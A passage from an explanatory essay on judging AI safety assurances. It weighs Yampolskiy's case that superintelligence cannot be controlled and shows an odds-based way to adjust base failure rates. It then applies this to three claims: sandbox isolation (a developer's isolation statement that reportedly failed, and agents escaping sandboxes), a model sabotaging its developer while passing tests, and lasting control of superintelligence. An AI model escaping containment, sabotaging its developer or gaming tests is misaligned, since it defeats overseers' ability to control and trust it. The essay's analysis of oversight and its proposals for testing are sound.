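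Yampolskiy also requires 100 percent certainty, a standard no airliner or medicine meets. He replies that partial safety is meaningless when the danger is extinction. The stakes justify a far stricter standard, but a 1 percent risk of extinction is much better than a 90 percent risk. He also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a noughts-and-crosses program, and leaves the systems between these extremes, including today's agents, for later work.

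Yampolskiy quotes people who disagree with him. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued that early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it has no solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI, pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Yampolskiy makes a stronger case when he says that nobody has proved control possible. His argument is a good reason to reject an unconditional guarantee that superintelligence will stay controllable, but not to reject a claim that the risk is low.

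### Turning a failure rate into odds

For narrower claims, it is possible to start from a surveyed failure rate and adjust it. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The withdrawal rate for new drugs, about 2 percent, gives starting odds of failure of 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204. Each feature of the new claim multiplies these odds by the feature's frequency among failed assurances divided by its frequency among successful ones. Nobody has measured these ratios for AI, so the multipliers in the table are only illustrative.

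| Feature of the claim | Mild | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent test | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
| The speaker judges their own evidence | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×2 |
| New kind of technology | ×1.5 | ×3 | ×5 |
| The same control has failed before | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
| All four together | ×6 | ×90 | ×800 |
| **Chance of failure, starting from 2%** | 11% | 65% | 94% |
| **Chance of failure, starting from 20%** | 60% | 96% | 99.5% |

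The middle column works out as

0.0204 × 90 ≈ 1.84

1.84 / (1 + 1.84) ≈ 65%

The answer ranges from 11 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the inputs, none of which is absurd. For example, the strong multiplier for novelty is roughly how much worse the odds were for rocket families' first five launches than for all their launches. A single figure from such a calculation mostly reflects the assumptions of the person quoting it.

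Testing can make a large difference. If outsiders had tested a claim as thoroughly as a typical new drug is tested (×1 instead of ×4), and the other middle values were unchanged, its chance of failing would be 31 percent. After a much tougher test (×0.25), it would be 10 percent.

The method can also count the same weakness twice. New technologies are usually untested, so multiplying for both wrongly treats them as independent. Drug makers also have a stake in their products, so the second row should reflect only what is worse about AI, which is that developers often judge their own evidence while a regulator judges the drug maker's. The comparison also depends on the period, because the drug figure covers years of use and a developer may be talking about next month.

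### Three claims about AI

**The test environment is isolated.** History is most useful for judging this claim. All four adjustments applied to OpenAI's statement of August 2026, assuming that no independent test existed because none had been published. The middle column would therefore have given the statement a 65 percent chance of failing. It did fail, but one failure is little evidence that the figure is right. A developer could soon replace the drug rate with a better estimate by telling agents to escape from the sandbox and counting how often they succeed. Such a test takes days or weeks, and people can fix the problems they find.

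**A given model will not sabotage its developer.** If the control has not failed before, the middle multipliers come to 18, which raises a 2 percent starting chance of sabotage to 27 percent and a 0.1 percent chance to 1.8 percent. The answer depends mainly on the starting figure, which no survey can supply because nobody has a large set of similar models with a known share of saboteurs. Testing also helps less here, since a model bent on sabotage would have a reason to pass. History can still help people judge whether a company looks hard for bad news and reports it, but it offers very little evidence about what a particular model would do.

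The calculation is useless for the claim that superintelligence will stay under control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has "no useful reference class", and for superintelligence that seems plainly right. Nobody can test a system that does not exist, and people do not agree on what would count as failure. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, separates loss of control into deviation, bounded loss and strict loss, and an assurance could hold for one and fail for another.

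The record can still help listeners decide how much weight to give an assurance. Someone who claims that superintelligence will stay under control has no direct test to rely on and would probably sound the same if they were wrong, so the claim should barely change anyone's mind. A listener who put the risk at 5 percent and one who put it at 50 percent should both stay near their original estimates, and the history of chemicals or reactors can't settle which of them is right.

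### What would make an assurance more believable

Some of this costs a developer very little:

- **A claim that can fail.** The developer names the harm, the limit and the period, and gives a probability instead of "very unlikely".
- **A test that a bad control would probably fail.** People who want to break the control should run it, and the developer should publish the attempts that succeeded.
- **Rehearsals of emergency measures, such as automatic stops.**
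- **Reviewers who can publish without the company's permission.** A veto weakens a review even if the company never uses it.
- **A count of near misses, with the number of runs searched.** Nineteen incidents could be a good or a terrible result, depending on how many runs there were.
- **Something to lose.** Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would make a careless assurance expensive.
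- **A stated condition for withdrawing the claim, with somebody outside the company deciding whether it has been met.** Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol had no such judge.
- **Slow expansion, as with Waymo's cars.**

A company that does all this will publish more embarrassing facts than one that does none of it. If customers and regulators punish it for that, its competitors will learn not to publish theirs.
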